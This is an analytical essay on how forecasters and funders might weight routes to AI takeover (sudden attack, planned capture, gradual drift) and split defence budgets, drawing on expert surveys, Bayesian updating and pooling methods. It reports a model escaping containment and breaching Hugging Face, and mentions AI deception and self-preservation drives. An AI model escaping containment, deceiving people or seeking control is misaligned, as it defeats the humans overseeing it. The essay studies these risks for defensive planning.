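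This puts loss of human agency below dangerous capabilities and below weapons and cyberattacks, and possibly level with misalignment. It was not in the top five for average severity or for top concerns. A shortage of specialists is unlikely to explain its ranking, because 127 experts claimed to know about it, more than for any of the five risks in the table.

### Matching the risks to the routes

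None of these figures is the probability of a takeover, because the threshold for catastrophe can be met in other ways. Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, and raised it to $100 billion after experts in a trial pointed out that some risks already do more than $10 billion of damage a year. A few very bad years of AI-assisted fraud or ransomware could cross even the higher threshold without a takeover.

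The category of weapons and cyberattacks also has little to do with takeover, because it covers people using AI as a weapon. If AI systems broke into computers for their own purposes, Saeri and colleagues would count the harm under dangerous capabilities, which includes harm from misuse, misalignment and accidents. The 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks is therefore not an estimate for the hacking route that Buterin describes, in which the AI itself is the attacker. The 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities is closer, but it includes an unknown amount of misuse by humans.

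Power centralization is a gradual process and scored 18 per cent, nearly as high as cyberattack, but this does not directly support the charge against d/acc. Saeri and colleagues define it as power and resources concentrating in certain groups, especially those who own or have access to powerful AI. To use the 18 per cent as evidence for gradual capture, a forecaster would have to multiply it by the chance that control then passes from those groups to the AI systems, which the panel did not estimate.

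Even loss of human agency is an imperfect match for drift, because its definition includes people feeling disempowered and losing mental abilities through disuse. A country could have many such people and still have a government able to switch off its AI systems.

The percentages also can't be turned into weights by dividing each one by their total, because some categories overlap and some are steps towards others. Saeri and colleagues give the example of an AI that helps to make a biological weapon, which could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competitive dynamics, in which developers race one another and release unsafe systems, is mostly a cause of other risks. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe.

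The five-year horizon affects gradual capture more than the other routes. Saeri and colleagues chose it because they thought estimates for ten or fifteen years ahead would be much more uncertain. Someone certain that humans will gradually lose control by 2050 could reasonably see almost no chance of that process being complete by 2030. A low rating for gradual capture in this study therefore doesn't rule out giving it a high weight over a longer period.

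The panel's ratings may also be biased. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to imagine security disasters becoming catastrophic than gradual social and economic changes doing so. If so, the ratings for gradual risks are probably too low, though there is no way to tell by how much.

### Whether forecasters rate gradual capture likeliest

As of October 2026, no published survey or forecasting question appears to ask people to divide the probability of takeover between sudden and gradual routes. The best-known forecasts give an overall probability for an outcome, whatever the route. According to Saeri and colleagues, participants in a Forecasting Research Institute tournament put the chance that AI would cause human extinction this century at roughly 3 per cent, but that figure doesn't cover a gradual takeover that leaves everyone alive. The question that Saeri and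 colleagues use for comparison, from the forecasting site Metaculus, asks whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, which could happen by any route and without a takeover.

Saeri and colleagues report that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. This is loose agreement, since estimates of 20 per cent and 2 per cent would count as agreeing.

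The well-known figures from individual researchers are no more helpful. Field contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 per cent, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Both figures are for the overall danger, so we can't tell from them how Yampolskiy would divide his 99 per cent among attack, planned capture and drift.

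The claim that forecasters rate gradual capture as the most likely route is therefore unsupported. In the 2021 survey, the scenario closest to gradual capture had about the same median as the others, and in the Delphi study, the closest risk fell outside the top five. Critics of d/acc can still use the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe to argue that gradual capture is likely, but they cannot cite an expert consensus. Supporters of d/acc also cannot cite the high rating for cyberattacks as proof that hacking is the most likely route to AI takeover.

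A useful survey would ask respondents to suppose that AI systems have taken control of the world by some distant date, such as 2075, and to divide 100 points among attack, planned capture, drift and other routes, with written rules for borderline cases. It would also ask how likely a takeover is overall. Ideally the respondents would include people with good forecasting records as well as AI specialists, because specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes. Saeri and colleagues list this among the limits of their panel.

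### Why experts disagree

Field surveyed people who study or work with AI to find out why they disagree about its dangers. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "AGI" here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

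| Statement | Share who agree | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
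| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Field found that the answers tended to fall into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that AIs would have no goals of their own, that people could switch them off, and that others exaggerated the risks. The rest saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to try to preserve themselves.

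On average, safety researchers and academics differ most over whether the risks are overstated. Among the beliefs that might explain this disagreement, they differ most over control. Their averages are more than one and a half points apart on whether people could turn AIs off, but only about a third of a point apart on whether AIs will develop a drive for self-preservation. These differences could easily change with a different sample. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from just seven people, and most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in the same fellowship in Cambridge.

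Attack and planned capture both require an AI that aims at control, so someone who thinks of AI as a tool should find them unlikely. Drift requires no such aim, so the same person may think a takeover very improbable and still believe that, if one happened, it would be gradual. One of Field's respondents came close to this view. Asked for the greatest misconception about catastrophic risk, the respondent said it was the idea that the risk comes from rogue AI, when slow harms to society can accumulate instead.

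This makes it hard to combine the views of sceptics and worriers. Suppose a sceptic thinks the chance of a takeover is 1 per cent, with 0.7 points of that from drift (gradual capture). A worrier thinks it is 30 per cent, with 6 points from drift. The sceptic gives drift 70 per cent of the weight and the worrier gives it 20, for an average of 45. Averaging their probabilities instead gives drift 3.35 points out of a total of 15.5, which is a weight of 22 per cent. The second method gives drift about half as much weight, even though neither person's opinion has changed. A survey that asks only for weights, as the 2021 survey did, can't show which average a funder is using.

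Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. About 63 per cent of his respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek many of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15 per cent thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the others. But people who were already worried may have gone looking for this research, and the correlations were fairly weak.

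He tested the effect of new information by randomly giving each respondent one of four short texts. Three were about the dangers of technology or AI, and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI. Opinions hardly changed, and the differences between the texts were not statistically significant. This was a weak test, because the texts were short and only 87 respondents continued past them.

The Delphi study is a stronger test because its experts read one another's reasons over three rounds. Saeri and colleagues still found sharp disagreement about the chance of catastrophe, especially for misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization. They attribute some of it to a lack of historical cases. The comments on misalignment divide along the same lines as Field's clusters. Some experts wrote that AI had already shown it could deceive people and that companies had not adopted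 adequate controls. Others wrote that AI had no real goals and that any harm would come from human values built into it. More discussion may still narrow this gap.

### How incidents should move the weights

In July 2026, news came out that an OpenAI model had broken out of containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) discussed the breach alongside the Delphi results and described it as adding to the debate about what can go wrong. The panel had finished its ratings in November 2025, so the breach did not influence them. The breach also does not confirm the ratings, since Saeri and colleagues would have classed it under dangerous capabilities rather than weapons and cyberattacks, a category that requires a human attacker.

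A forecaster can work out how far such an event should move the weights by using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence:

new weight of a route ∝ old weight × chance of seeing the incident if a takeover would come by that route

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the new weights have to be scaled to add up to 100. Suppose the old weights are 40 per cent for attack, 30 for planned capture, 20 for drift and 10 for other routes. The forecaster thinks a breach like this one had a 60 per cent chance of happening by now if the world is heading for attack, 50 per cent if it is heading for planned capture, and 40 per cent otherwise. Multiplying each old weight by the matching chance and scaling the results gives new weights of 47 per cent for attack, 29 for planned capture, 16 for drift and 8 for other routes.

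The weights change only modestly because the breach was fairly likely whatever the route. A capable model in weak containment might break out even in a world where humans would eventually lose control through dependence on AI. A forecaster who thought the breach equally likely whatever the route should not change the weights at all.

An incident may be evidence about only one step of a takeover. The breach is good evidence that a model can break out of containment and get into another company's systems, but much weaker evidence that it could keep that access or use it to control anything important. Suppose a takeover by attack requires an escape, with a chance of 50 per cent, and then control of vital systems, with a chance of 10 per cent after an escape. The chance of a takeover by this route is then 5 per cent. If the breach raises the chance of an escape to 90 per cent, the total rises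 to 9 per cent. Further escapes can raise it only to 10 per cent, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the second step. Treating every new breach as new evidence for the cyber route would therefore count much the same evidence many times.

Gradual capture does not produce distinct incidents, since nobody can date the moment when a firm comes to depend on its software. Suppose a researcher collects 20 incidents in a year, all of them cyberattacks. Weighting the routes by number of incidents would give cyberattacks 100 per cent and gradual capture nothing. But the researcher would have found no incidents of gradual capture whether or not it was under way, so under Bayes' rule their absence should leave its weight almost unchanged.

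Evidence for drift has to come from trends. Researchers could measure how many hiring, lending and purchasing decisions organisations leave to AI, and how often they take those decisions back when something goes wrong. They could also track labour's share of national income and how much governments depend on taxing wages. A long fall in both would be evidence that ordinary people are losing influence, though it would not show that the influence had passed to AI. If AI did far more work for ten years while people kept overruling it and taking decisions back, that would be a reason to give drift less weight.

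How people respond to an incident is also evidence about drift. If a company withdraws its agents after a breach and manages without them, humans can evidently still take back control. If it keeps them running because its competitors do, or because its staff can no longer do the work, the breach is evidence for gradual capture as well as attack.

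## Scoring a defence by likelihood and by what it can change

A funder needs to know both how likely each route to takeover is and how much spending can reduce the risk from it. The household with three doors could buy only one lock, so it had three options to compare. A funder can divide its budget in any proportions, so to compare the possible divisions it needs a rule for how the chance of takeover falls as spending rises.

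### The risk that remains

Residual risk is the chance of takeover that remains after the defences are in place. Let pᵢ be the likelihood weight of route i, xᵢ the money spent on defending against it, and kᵢ the effectiveness of that money. Then

R = Σ pᵢ · exp(−kᵢ · xᵢ)

The symbol Σ means "add up over all the routes", and exp(−kx) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −kx. It equals 1 when spending is zero and shrinks towards 0 as spending grows. If k is 0.3, one unit of money removes about 26 per cent of the risk on a route, and the next unit removes 26 per cent of what is left. If k is 0.1, each unit removes about 10 per cent. Halving the risk on a route costs 2.3 units when k is 0.3, 6.9 when k is 0.1, and nearly 35 when k is 0.02.

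The weights are conditional on a takeover attempt or drift occurring, so R is too. A forecaster who puts the chance of any attempt or drift at 10 per cent and calculates an R of 0.38 should therefore put the chance of takeover at 3.8 per cent. The formula also sets R = 1 for an undefended world, as if every attempt there would succeed.

The same curve appears in search theory, which the mathematician Bernard Koopman began to develop in the 1940s and which navies and rescue services still use. A search team has limited hours and a map of how likely a sunken ship is to be in each place. The longer it searches one patch, the less each further hour there adds. Hong (2022), in *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans*, stresses that the probabilities on the map are always subjective, because nobody has a true distribution to compare them with. Likelihood weights for takeover are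 subjective in the same way. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses an exponential curve of this kind for AI, but does not divide the risk into routes.

The curve is an assumption about diminishing returns. Computer security offers some support for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes Gordon and Loeb's 2002 proof that, under broad assumptions, a firm should never spend more than about 37 per cent of its expected loss on protecting information, and should often spend far less, because the last weaknesses are the most expensive to remove. The theorem covers a family of plausible curves but doesn't establish that real defences follow them. Even in search theory, the exponential curve doesn't always fit. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, considered it fairly realistic for many military uses but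 saw definite drawbacks in others.

### Finding the best split

The score of a defence is the amount by which a little more spending on it would lower the residual risk, per unit of money. In the formula, that is the slope of the curve:

score of route i = pᵢ · kᵢ · exp(−kᵢ · xᵢ)

Before anyone has spent anything, the score is simply pᵢ · kᵢ, likelihood multiplied by effectiveness. It falls as the money accumulates.

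Suppose that at some point biological defence has a score of 0.05 and cyber defence a score of 0.03. Moving a small sum from cyber to biological defence would lower the total risk. As the money moves, the biological score falls and the cyber score rises, and the funder should stop when they are equal. At the best split, therefore, every route that receives money has the same score. Call that common score λ (lambda). Setting the score equal to λ and solving for the spending gives

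xᵢ = (1/kᵢ) · ln(pᵢ · kᵢ / λ)

where ln is the natural logarithm, the reverse of exp. If pᵢ · kᵢ is below λ, the formula gives a negative number and the route should get nothing, since even the first unit spent there would achieve less than the last unit spent elsewhere.

λ is thus the gain from the last unit in the budget. If it is 0.027, one more unit would lower the residual risk by a little under 3 percentage points. To find it, a funder starts with a high λ, at which no route qualifies for money, and lowers it until the spending on all routes adds up to the budget. Hong describes planners doing this for a search. They begin with the most attractive patch of sea, where attractiveness depends on the effort already spent there, and admit other patches as the standard falls. A plan built this way is also the best one at every stage. If someone cuts the budget halfway through, the searchers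 have already used their hours as well as they could have, and the same would be true of a funder who pays for defences in order of score.

The rule depends on likelihood only through a logarithm. If two routes have the same k and both receive funding, the first should get ln(p₁/p₂)/k more than the second. If the first is ten times likelier and k is 1, it should get 2.3 units more, which splits a budget of 10 into about 6.2 and 3.8. Dividing the budget in proportion to likelihood would give 9.1 and 0.9. Forecasters who disagree about a route's likelihood by a factor of ten may therefore want fairly similar budgets.

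This is reassuring only if k is high. If k is 0.1 for both routes, the difference is 23 units, more than the whole budget, and the less likely route gets nothing. Disputes about likelihood change the best split of the budget most when the defences are weak.

### Two panels with the same budget

Two hypothetical panels of experts each advise a funder with 10 units to spend. To keep the arithmetic short, they consider only biological attack, cyberattack and gradual capture. Both accept that k is 0.3 for the two kinds of attack and 0.1 for capture, but they disagree about which route is likely.

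| | Biological attack | Cyberattack | Gradual capture | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A's weights | 40% | 40% | 20% | |
| Panel A's best spending | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Panel B's weights | 15% | 15% | 70% | |
| Panel B's best spending | 1.1 | 1.1 | 7.8 | 0.54 |

Panel A's starting scores are 0.12 for each attack route and 0.02 for capture. Spending 5 units on each attack route lowers its score to 0.12 · exp(−1.5), or about 0.027. That is still above 0.02, so capture gets no funding, although Panel A thinks one takeover in five would happen that way. Capture makes up more than half of the remaining risk of 0.38. Panel A would begin to fund capture if its budget rose above about 12 units, or if it raised the weight on capture above about 25 per cent.

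Panel B's starting scores are 0.045 for each kind of attack and 0.07 for capture, so it should give the first 4.4 units to capture alone. The three scores are then equal, and it should give 60% of the rest to capture and 20% to each kind of attack. Panel B ends with more residual risk because it believes the danger lies mostly in capture, where spending reduces risk more slowly.

If the panels had divided their money in proportion to the weights, Panel A would have been left with a risk of 0.40 and Panel B would still have been left with 0.54. So in this example, a funder who trusts its weights but does not know k loses little by dividing its money this way. The loss grows when the routes differ more in how well money reduces their risk.

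### If little can be done about capture

The value of 0.1 for capture is invented, and a critic could call it far too high, since even Kulveit and colleagues have no concrete plan. The next table keeps Panel B's weights and changes only the effectiveness of spending on capture.

| k for capture | Spending on each kind of attack | Spending on capture | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.0 | 0 | 0.77 |
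| 0.02 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.76 |
| 0.05 | 1.9 | 6.2 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 7.8 | 0.54 |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 6.8 | 0.28 |

With k at 0.02, Panel B should put 8 of its 10 units into defences against attack, even though it thinks capture is more than twice as likely as both kinds of attack together. So a funder's decision to spend mostly on biology and cybersecurity does not show that it thinks those routes are the most likely. It may agree with its critics about the likelihoods but doubt that anyone knows how to spend money effectively against capture. Critics of d/acc need to answer that doubt as well as forecast how likely each route is.

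Spending on capture first rises with k and then falls, because a very effective defence needs less money. Jones found the same pattern for AI risk as a whole. He varied the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year of national income would eliminate. The best level of annual spending was 7.2 per cent of GDP when that fraction was 20 per cent, 15.8 per cent when it was 50 per cent, and 12.5 per cent when it was 80 per cent.

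The table can also be used to estimate the value of research. If research into better remedies raised k for capture from 0.02 to 0.05, Panel B's residual risk would fall from 0.76 to 0.68. Without the research, Panel B would need a budget of about 16 units instead of 10 to get the same reduction. A panel that thinks capture is likely and intractable therefore has good reason to fund research into remedies, even though it shouldn't yet spend much on existing ones.

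Dividing the money in proportion to the weights does worse here. With k at 0.02, it would give 7 units to capture and leave a risk of 0.80.

The method stays the same if spending cannot remove all of the risk, but the result changes. Jones assumes that some of the risk will remain however much is spent, and his baseline sets that part at half. If the same is true of capture, spending can reduce only half of Panel B's 70 per cent, so the starting score for capture halves. With k back at 0.1, the best split becomes 2.5, 2.5 and 5, and the residual risk is 0.70.

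Suppose instead that Jedlička is right about public resistance, and that half of all drifts would stop without a funder's help. The starting score for capture halves again and the best split is the same, but the residual risk is only 0.35. The difference between the two cases doesn't matter for choosing between projects, but it does matter for deciding how worried to be or how large the budget should be.

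### What anyone knows about effectiveness

Nobody has measured k for any route to takeover. Measuring it would require knowing how much a defence lowered the chance of takeover and how much it cost. In his model, Jones uses a range of values, from spending having no effect to a year's national income removing 99 per cent of the removable risk. The best level of spending was zero in about a third of his simulations, mostly because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

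The most specific estimate from d/acc's side is for airborne disease. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin suggests that three kinds of protection together could cut transmission by "perhaps 10-20x". Filtering, ventilation and ultraviolet light might cut it by a factor of 4, tests that let infected people know within hours to quarantine by a factor of 3, and a general boost to the immune defences of the lungs and airways by a factor of 1.5, which multiply to 18. He believes a cut of this size would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, including measles, and that the theoretical limits are far higher.

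These are guesses, and Buterin calls the essay's arguments speculative. He cites no trial to support the three factors. Multiplying them assumes that the measures don't overlap, but people who quarantine at home get less benefit from clean air at the office. It also assumes that almost everyone has the protection. The estimate concerns transmission, so a funder would still need a price and an estimate of how often slowing a plague would stop a takeover. He concedes that the argument does not cover mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) or mosquito-sized killer drones. More modestly, he claims that a good chance of partial failure might deter an AI already in a strong position from attacking.

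Disease is also a case where the exponential curve can mislead. A hypothetical disease might spread from each infected person to 12 others. Better air cuts that to 3, and fast testing cuts it to 1, which holds the outbreak steady. The immune boost then cuts it to about 0.7. On an exponential curve this last measure would be worth the least, but here it makes the outbreak die out instead of persisting. A funder who pays for a third of each measure may get much less than a third of the benefit, so for biological defence it may be better to fund a whole package or none of it.

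Forecasters have also estimated how much safeguards could reduce biological risk. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert initially put the chance at 0.3 per cent. The estimate rose to 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. Even with that AI capability, it fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies prevented users from getting round their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

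That is a fall of about two thirds, and it removes nearly nine tenths of the risk that AI had added. The safeguards are mostly rules for companies, so they may cost little. But the study concerned people who use AI to cause epidemics. Screening DNA orders might also obstruct an AI trying to buy DNA, but preventing users from misleading a model does nothing to stop a model that chooses to attack. A funder could apply part of the two-thirds reduction to takeover risk, though nobody has estimated how much.

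Experiments can at least improve estimates of biological risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that, after a randomised trial in mid-2025 of how much language models help people with laboratory work, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their estimates also moved closer together once they had seen the results and one another's forecasts. It is hard to imagine an equally quick trial for gradual capture.

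Buterin gives no number for cyberattack, but he expects defenders to win in the long run, because software developers with good AI tools will find the bugs in their code before they release it. In the short run, an attacker who alone had a superhuman bug-finder would find many bugs. His evidence is a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, taken from an AI-compiled literature survey, and he admits that he is more optimistic than most specialists. If he is right, k for cyber defence is low now and will rise, so it would be worth getting the tools to defenders quickly, and a funder should expect to recalculate the split every few years.

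His remarks on persuasion apply to planned capture. Giving everyone a personal AI that checks what they read would be slow. He argues that if the important decisions all fall within one election cycle, protecting the politicians, officials and programmers who make them may be enough. Protecting a few thousand people costs far less than protecting billions, so k could be quite high for this route. That is plausible but untested, and an AI might win over the same people by giving them good advice, which a checking tool is unlikely to flag.

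### Attack and power centralization in the Delphi study

The best available comparison between attack and a gradual process comes from the Delphi study described earlier. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to rate each risk under business as usual, and again assuming that organisations and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce it. The figures are the average estimated chance of catastrophic harm by 2030.

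| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The fall for power centralization is nearly the same as the fall for weapons and cyberattacks. It should have been much smaller if gradual processes were far harder to influence than attacks. Assuming equal spending on both, the figures imply that k for power centralization is about 88 per cent of k for weapons and cyberattacks, compared with a third in the example with the two panels and a fifteenth in the pessimistic version.

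Using the higher ratio in the example, with k at 0.3 for attack and 0.26 for capture, changes the advice to Panel A most. Panel A should now spend 4.2, 4.2 and 1.6, so even a panel that thinks capture is unlikely should fund some work on it. Panel B should spend 1.5, 1.5 and 7.

Competitive dynamics fell by the largest proportion of the four. Competition also drives the drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe, so if measures against racing are that effective, they might slow gradual capture at an early step.

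Saeri and colleagues offer three explanations for the larger reductions in higher-rated risks. The panel may have thought those risks easier to reduce, mitigations may already have been under way, or high estimates may have had more room to fall. The study's design cannot separate these explanations, and they write that it "leaves this tractability untouched". Comparing proportional reductions partly addresses the third explanation but not the other two.

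They also kept the description of the mitigations short, because they feared that a figure such as a percentage of GDP would anchor the answers. The experts may therefore have imagined different policies. The study doesn't specify the cost of the mitigations, so no evidence supports the assumption of equal spending. Breaking up a dominant company may take far more money and political effort than patching software.

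The experts may have used a rule of thumb. Their average severity estimates fell for all 24 risks by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on a five-point scale, a narrow range for risks as different as toxic content and engineered weapons. If many experts took a similar amount off every estimate because "mitigations help somewhat", the falls would be similar however effective the mitigations were.

Both risks are also poor stand-ins for routes to takeover, since they concern what humans do with AI. Taxes and competition law might restrain a rich company but do little once its software makes the decisions. One panellist called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the firms that build AI are also best placed to capture its benefits. The written results don't include such a pair of figures for loss of human agency.

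The study is therefore weak evidence that capture is not much harder to influence than attack. It doesn't justify a ratio of 88 per cent, but a critic or defender of d/acc who assumes a ratio of one fifteenth also needs evidence for it. The best argument for a low ratio is still that nobody has a concrete plan, which could change with a few years of work.

### Defences that cover several routes

So far each defence has protected against one route. Many protect against more than one, and the score should count all of them. Suppose cyber defence lowers the risk of cyberattack with a k of 0.3 and also lowers the risk of capture with a k of 0.05, perhaps because secure records let people see what an AI has decided and reverse it. With Panel B's weights, its starting score is

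0.15 · 0.3 + 0.70 · 0.05 = 0.08

This is higher than the 0.07 for the work aimed directly at capture. A panel that thinks capture is by far the most likely route should then fund cyber defence first. The 0.05 is invented, but the example shows how a panel can underrate a project by listing it under a single route.

Saeri and colleagues argue that AI developers may reduce several risks at once by building a safeguard into a model, because one model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons. They think such safeguards cannot fix problems of market structure and the distribution of wealth, which call for competition policy, labour protection and new institutions. A funder should not credit a project with protecting against drift merely because it makes a model safer.

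### Money already spent

Effective altruists often judge a cause by its scale, tractability and neglectedness. The first two correspond roughly to p and k. A route is neglected if little money has already gone into defending against it. If others have already spent yᵢ on route i, the score of a further unit is

pᵢ · kᵢ · exp(−kᵢ · (yᵢ + xᵢ))

Neglectedness raises a score because the early, most productive spending is still available, but a route where p or k is close to zero will still score low.

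Spending by other funders can outweigh a large difference in likelihood. Panel A gives capture only 20 per cent, and with the original k values it should spend none of its 10 units on capture if nobody else is funding defences. If other funders have already spent 8 units on biological defence, 8 on cyber defence and nothing on capture, the score of each attack route falls from 0.12 to 0.011, while capture stays at 0.02. Panel A should then put 8.4 units into capture and 0.8 into each of the others.

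The general figures don't settle whether the real world looks like that. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts spending on AI safety and alignment research close to zero per cent of world GDP, and tiny even compared with the AI industry's own research budget. Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Both statements cover all AI safety work together, so they show that the field as a whole is underfunded, but not which route's defences are most underfunded.

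The choice of route is more contentious when the total budget is small. With only 4 units to spend and nothing spent before, Panel A should spend 2 on defences against each kind of attack and Panel B should spend all 4 on defences against capture, so their budgets would not overlap. With more money, both panels would also fund their second choices, and the budgets would begin to overlap. At today's level of spending, the advice depends heavily on which panel the funder believes, and a funder who thinks either might be right needs a further rule to decide.

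Past spending is also hard to count. Only some of what companies spend on cybersecurity to keep out ordinary criminals would also protect against a hostile AI. Spending by hospitals and vaccine makers raises the same problem for biology. The yᵢ in the formula should include only the spending that lowers the chance of takeover, and a funder who counts all of it will think these routes are better defended than they are. For capture, competition authorities and trade unions may already be doing useful work that nobody labels as AI safety.

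Past spending can also be counted twice. An expert who estimates how much an extra million dollars would achieve today has already allowed for what others have spent. The Delphi panel did this implicitly, since business as usual includes existing practices. A funder who starts from such an estimate should set yᵢ to zero, because subtracting past spending again would understate the expert's estimate for well-funded routes.

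## Allocating when the likelihoods are disputed

Panel A puts 80 per cent of the weight on attack, and Panel B puts 70 per cent on gradual capture. A funder may find both panels sensible and have no way to tell which is right. It could combine the two sets of weights and plan for the result, or look for a plan that does tolerably well whichever panel is right.

In the examples below, the budget is still 10 units, k has its original values of 0.3 for each kind of attack and 0.1 for capture, and the panels agree on the overall chance of a takeover attempt or drift. If panels disagree about that chance, the funder should combine their absolute probabilities for each route, for the reason shown in the earlier example of the sceptic and the worrier.

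### Combining the panels' weights

The obvious method is to take an average. Statisticians call this linear pooling, and Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace it to 1961 and possibly back to Laplace:

pooled weight of a route = w_A · (Panel A's weight) + w_B · (Panel B's weight)

Here w_A and w_B measure how much the funder trusts each panel, and they add up to 1. If the funder trusts both panels equally, biological attack and cyberattack each get 0.275 and capture gets 0.45.

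Logarithmic pooling multiplies the weights instead of adding them:

pooled weight of a route ∝ (Panel A's weight)^w_A · (Panel B's weight)^w_B

With equal trust, this is the square root of the product, which comes to 0.245 for each kind of attack and 0.374 for capture. Dividing the three values by their total, 0.864, gives 0.283, 0.283 and 0.433.

For these two panels, the choice between linear and logarithmic pooling hardly matters. The best plan under the linear pool allocates about 3.2 units to each kind of attack and 3.6 to capture, while the best plan under the logarithmic pool allocates 3.35 to each and 3.3 to capture. The methods differ more when someone redraws the list of routes or new evidence arrives.

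Under linear pooling, the combined weight of a route depends only on what the panels said about that route. Dietrich and List report a proof from around 1980 that, with more than two possible outcomes, linear pooling is the only method that has this property and also leaves a unanimous opinion unchanged. So nobody can shift the result by adding or dividing entries. Suppose the funder divides capture into planned capture and drift. Panel A splits its 20 per cent into 18 and 2, and Panel B splits its 70 per cent into 14 and 56. Each panel's total for capture is unchanged, and the linear pool still gives capture 45 per cent. The logarithmic pool's figure drops from 43 per cent to 35, because that method gives little weight to any entry on which the panels sharply disagree. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, therefore treat choosing how to divide up the possibilities as the first step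 of the logarithmic method.

The advantage of logarithmic pooling is that it gives the same result whether evidence arrives before or after the panels' weights are combined. Suppose both panels agree that a breach like the one at Hugging Face had a 60 per cent chance of happening by now if the world is heading for attack, and a 40 per cent chance if it is heading for capture. By Bayes' rule, Panel A should lower its weight on capture from 20 per cent to 14, and Panel B from 70 to 61. The average of the new weights is 38 per cent. But a funder who averaged the panels' original weights and then applied Bayes' rule would get 35. The logarithmic pool gives 34 in either order. Dietrich and List warn that under linear pooling, someone could influence the answer by choosing when to release news.

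Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that this is a serious fault. In their example, Daniel thinks a horse called Sugar probably won yesterday's race and Fang thinks she probably lost. When the newspaper reports that she won, Daniel has earned more trust than Fang, so their views should no longer be averaged equally. They cite a theorem by Howard Raiffa, which multiplies each person's old share of trust by the probability that person gave to what happened, and then rescales the shares. Panel A in effect gave the breach a 56 per cent chance and Panel B 46 per cent. Panel A's share of trust should therefore rise from 50 per cent to 55, and the linear pool then gives capture 35 per cent in either order.

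*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) states that no pooling formula can have both advantages. It also reports a reply from the statistician Dennis Lindley and from Christian Genest and James Zidek, whose review *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986) is a standard reference. They argued that a pooled distribution isn't any one person's belief, so it need not behave like one.

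How to combine the experts' probabilities also depends on whether they share the same evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows that a logarithmic pool gives the opinion of an imaginary expert whose evidence is as strong as the experts' average. That makes sense if the experts are interpreting the same facts differently. If each had separate evidence, averaging would give too moderate a probability. Dietrich and List imagine climate experts who each start from a much lower figure and reach 90 per cent from private evidence. Together they should be more than 90 per cent sure, so in such cases Dietrich and List multiply the probabilities without taking a root. For the two panels, this would raise the probability of capture to 54 per cent. But people who study AI takeover mostly read the same papers and argue with one another, so multiplying would count many shared arguments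 twice.

Evidence on accuracy does not settle the choice between linear and logarithmic pooling, because it comes from forecasts that could be checked against outcomes, and takeover forecasts have no outcomes to check. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) cites two studies in which logarithmic pooling performed very well on real data. Clemen's *Combining forecasts* (1989), a review of more than 200 works, found that combining forecasts substantially improves accuracy and that simple methods often do about as well as complex ones. Since people still dispute how to divide up the routes, the linear pool seems the safer default here.

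### How far to trust each panel

Trusting disagreeing forecasters equally is itself a judgement, and it's hard to improve on. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report on when human-level AI might arrive, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare AI researchers, who know the subject, with superforecasters, who have good records on other questions. They find no empirical basis for weighting one group against the other. They also cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed.

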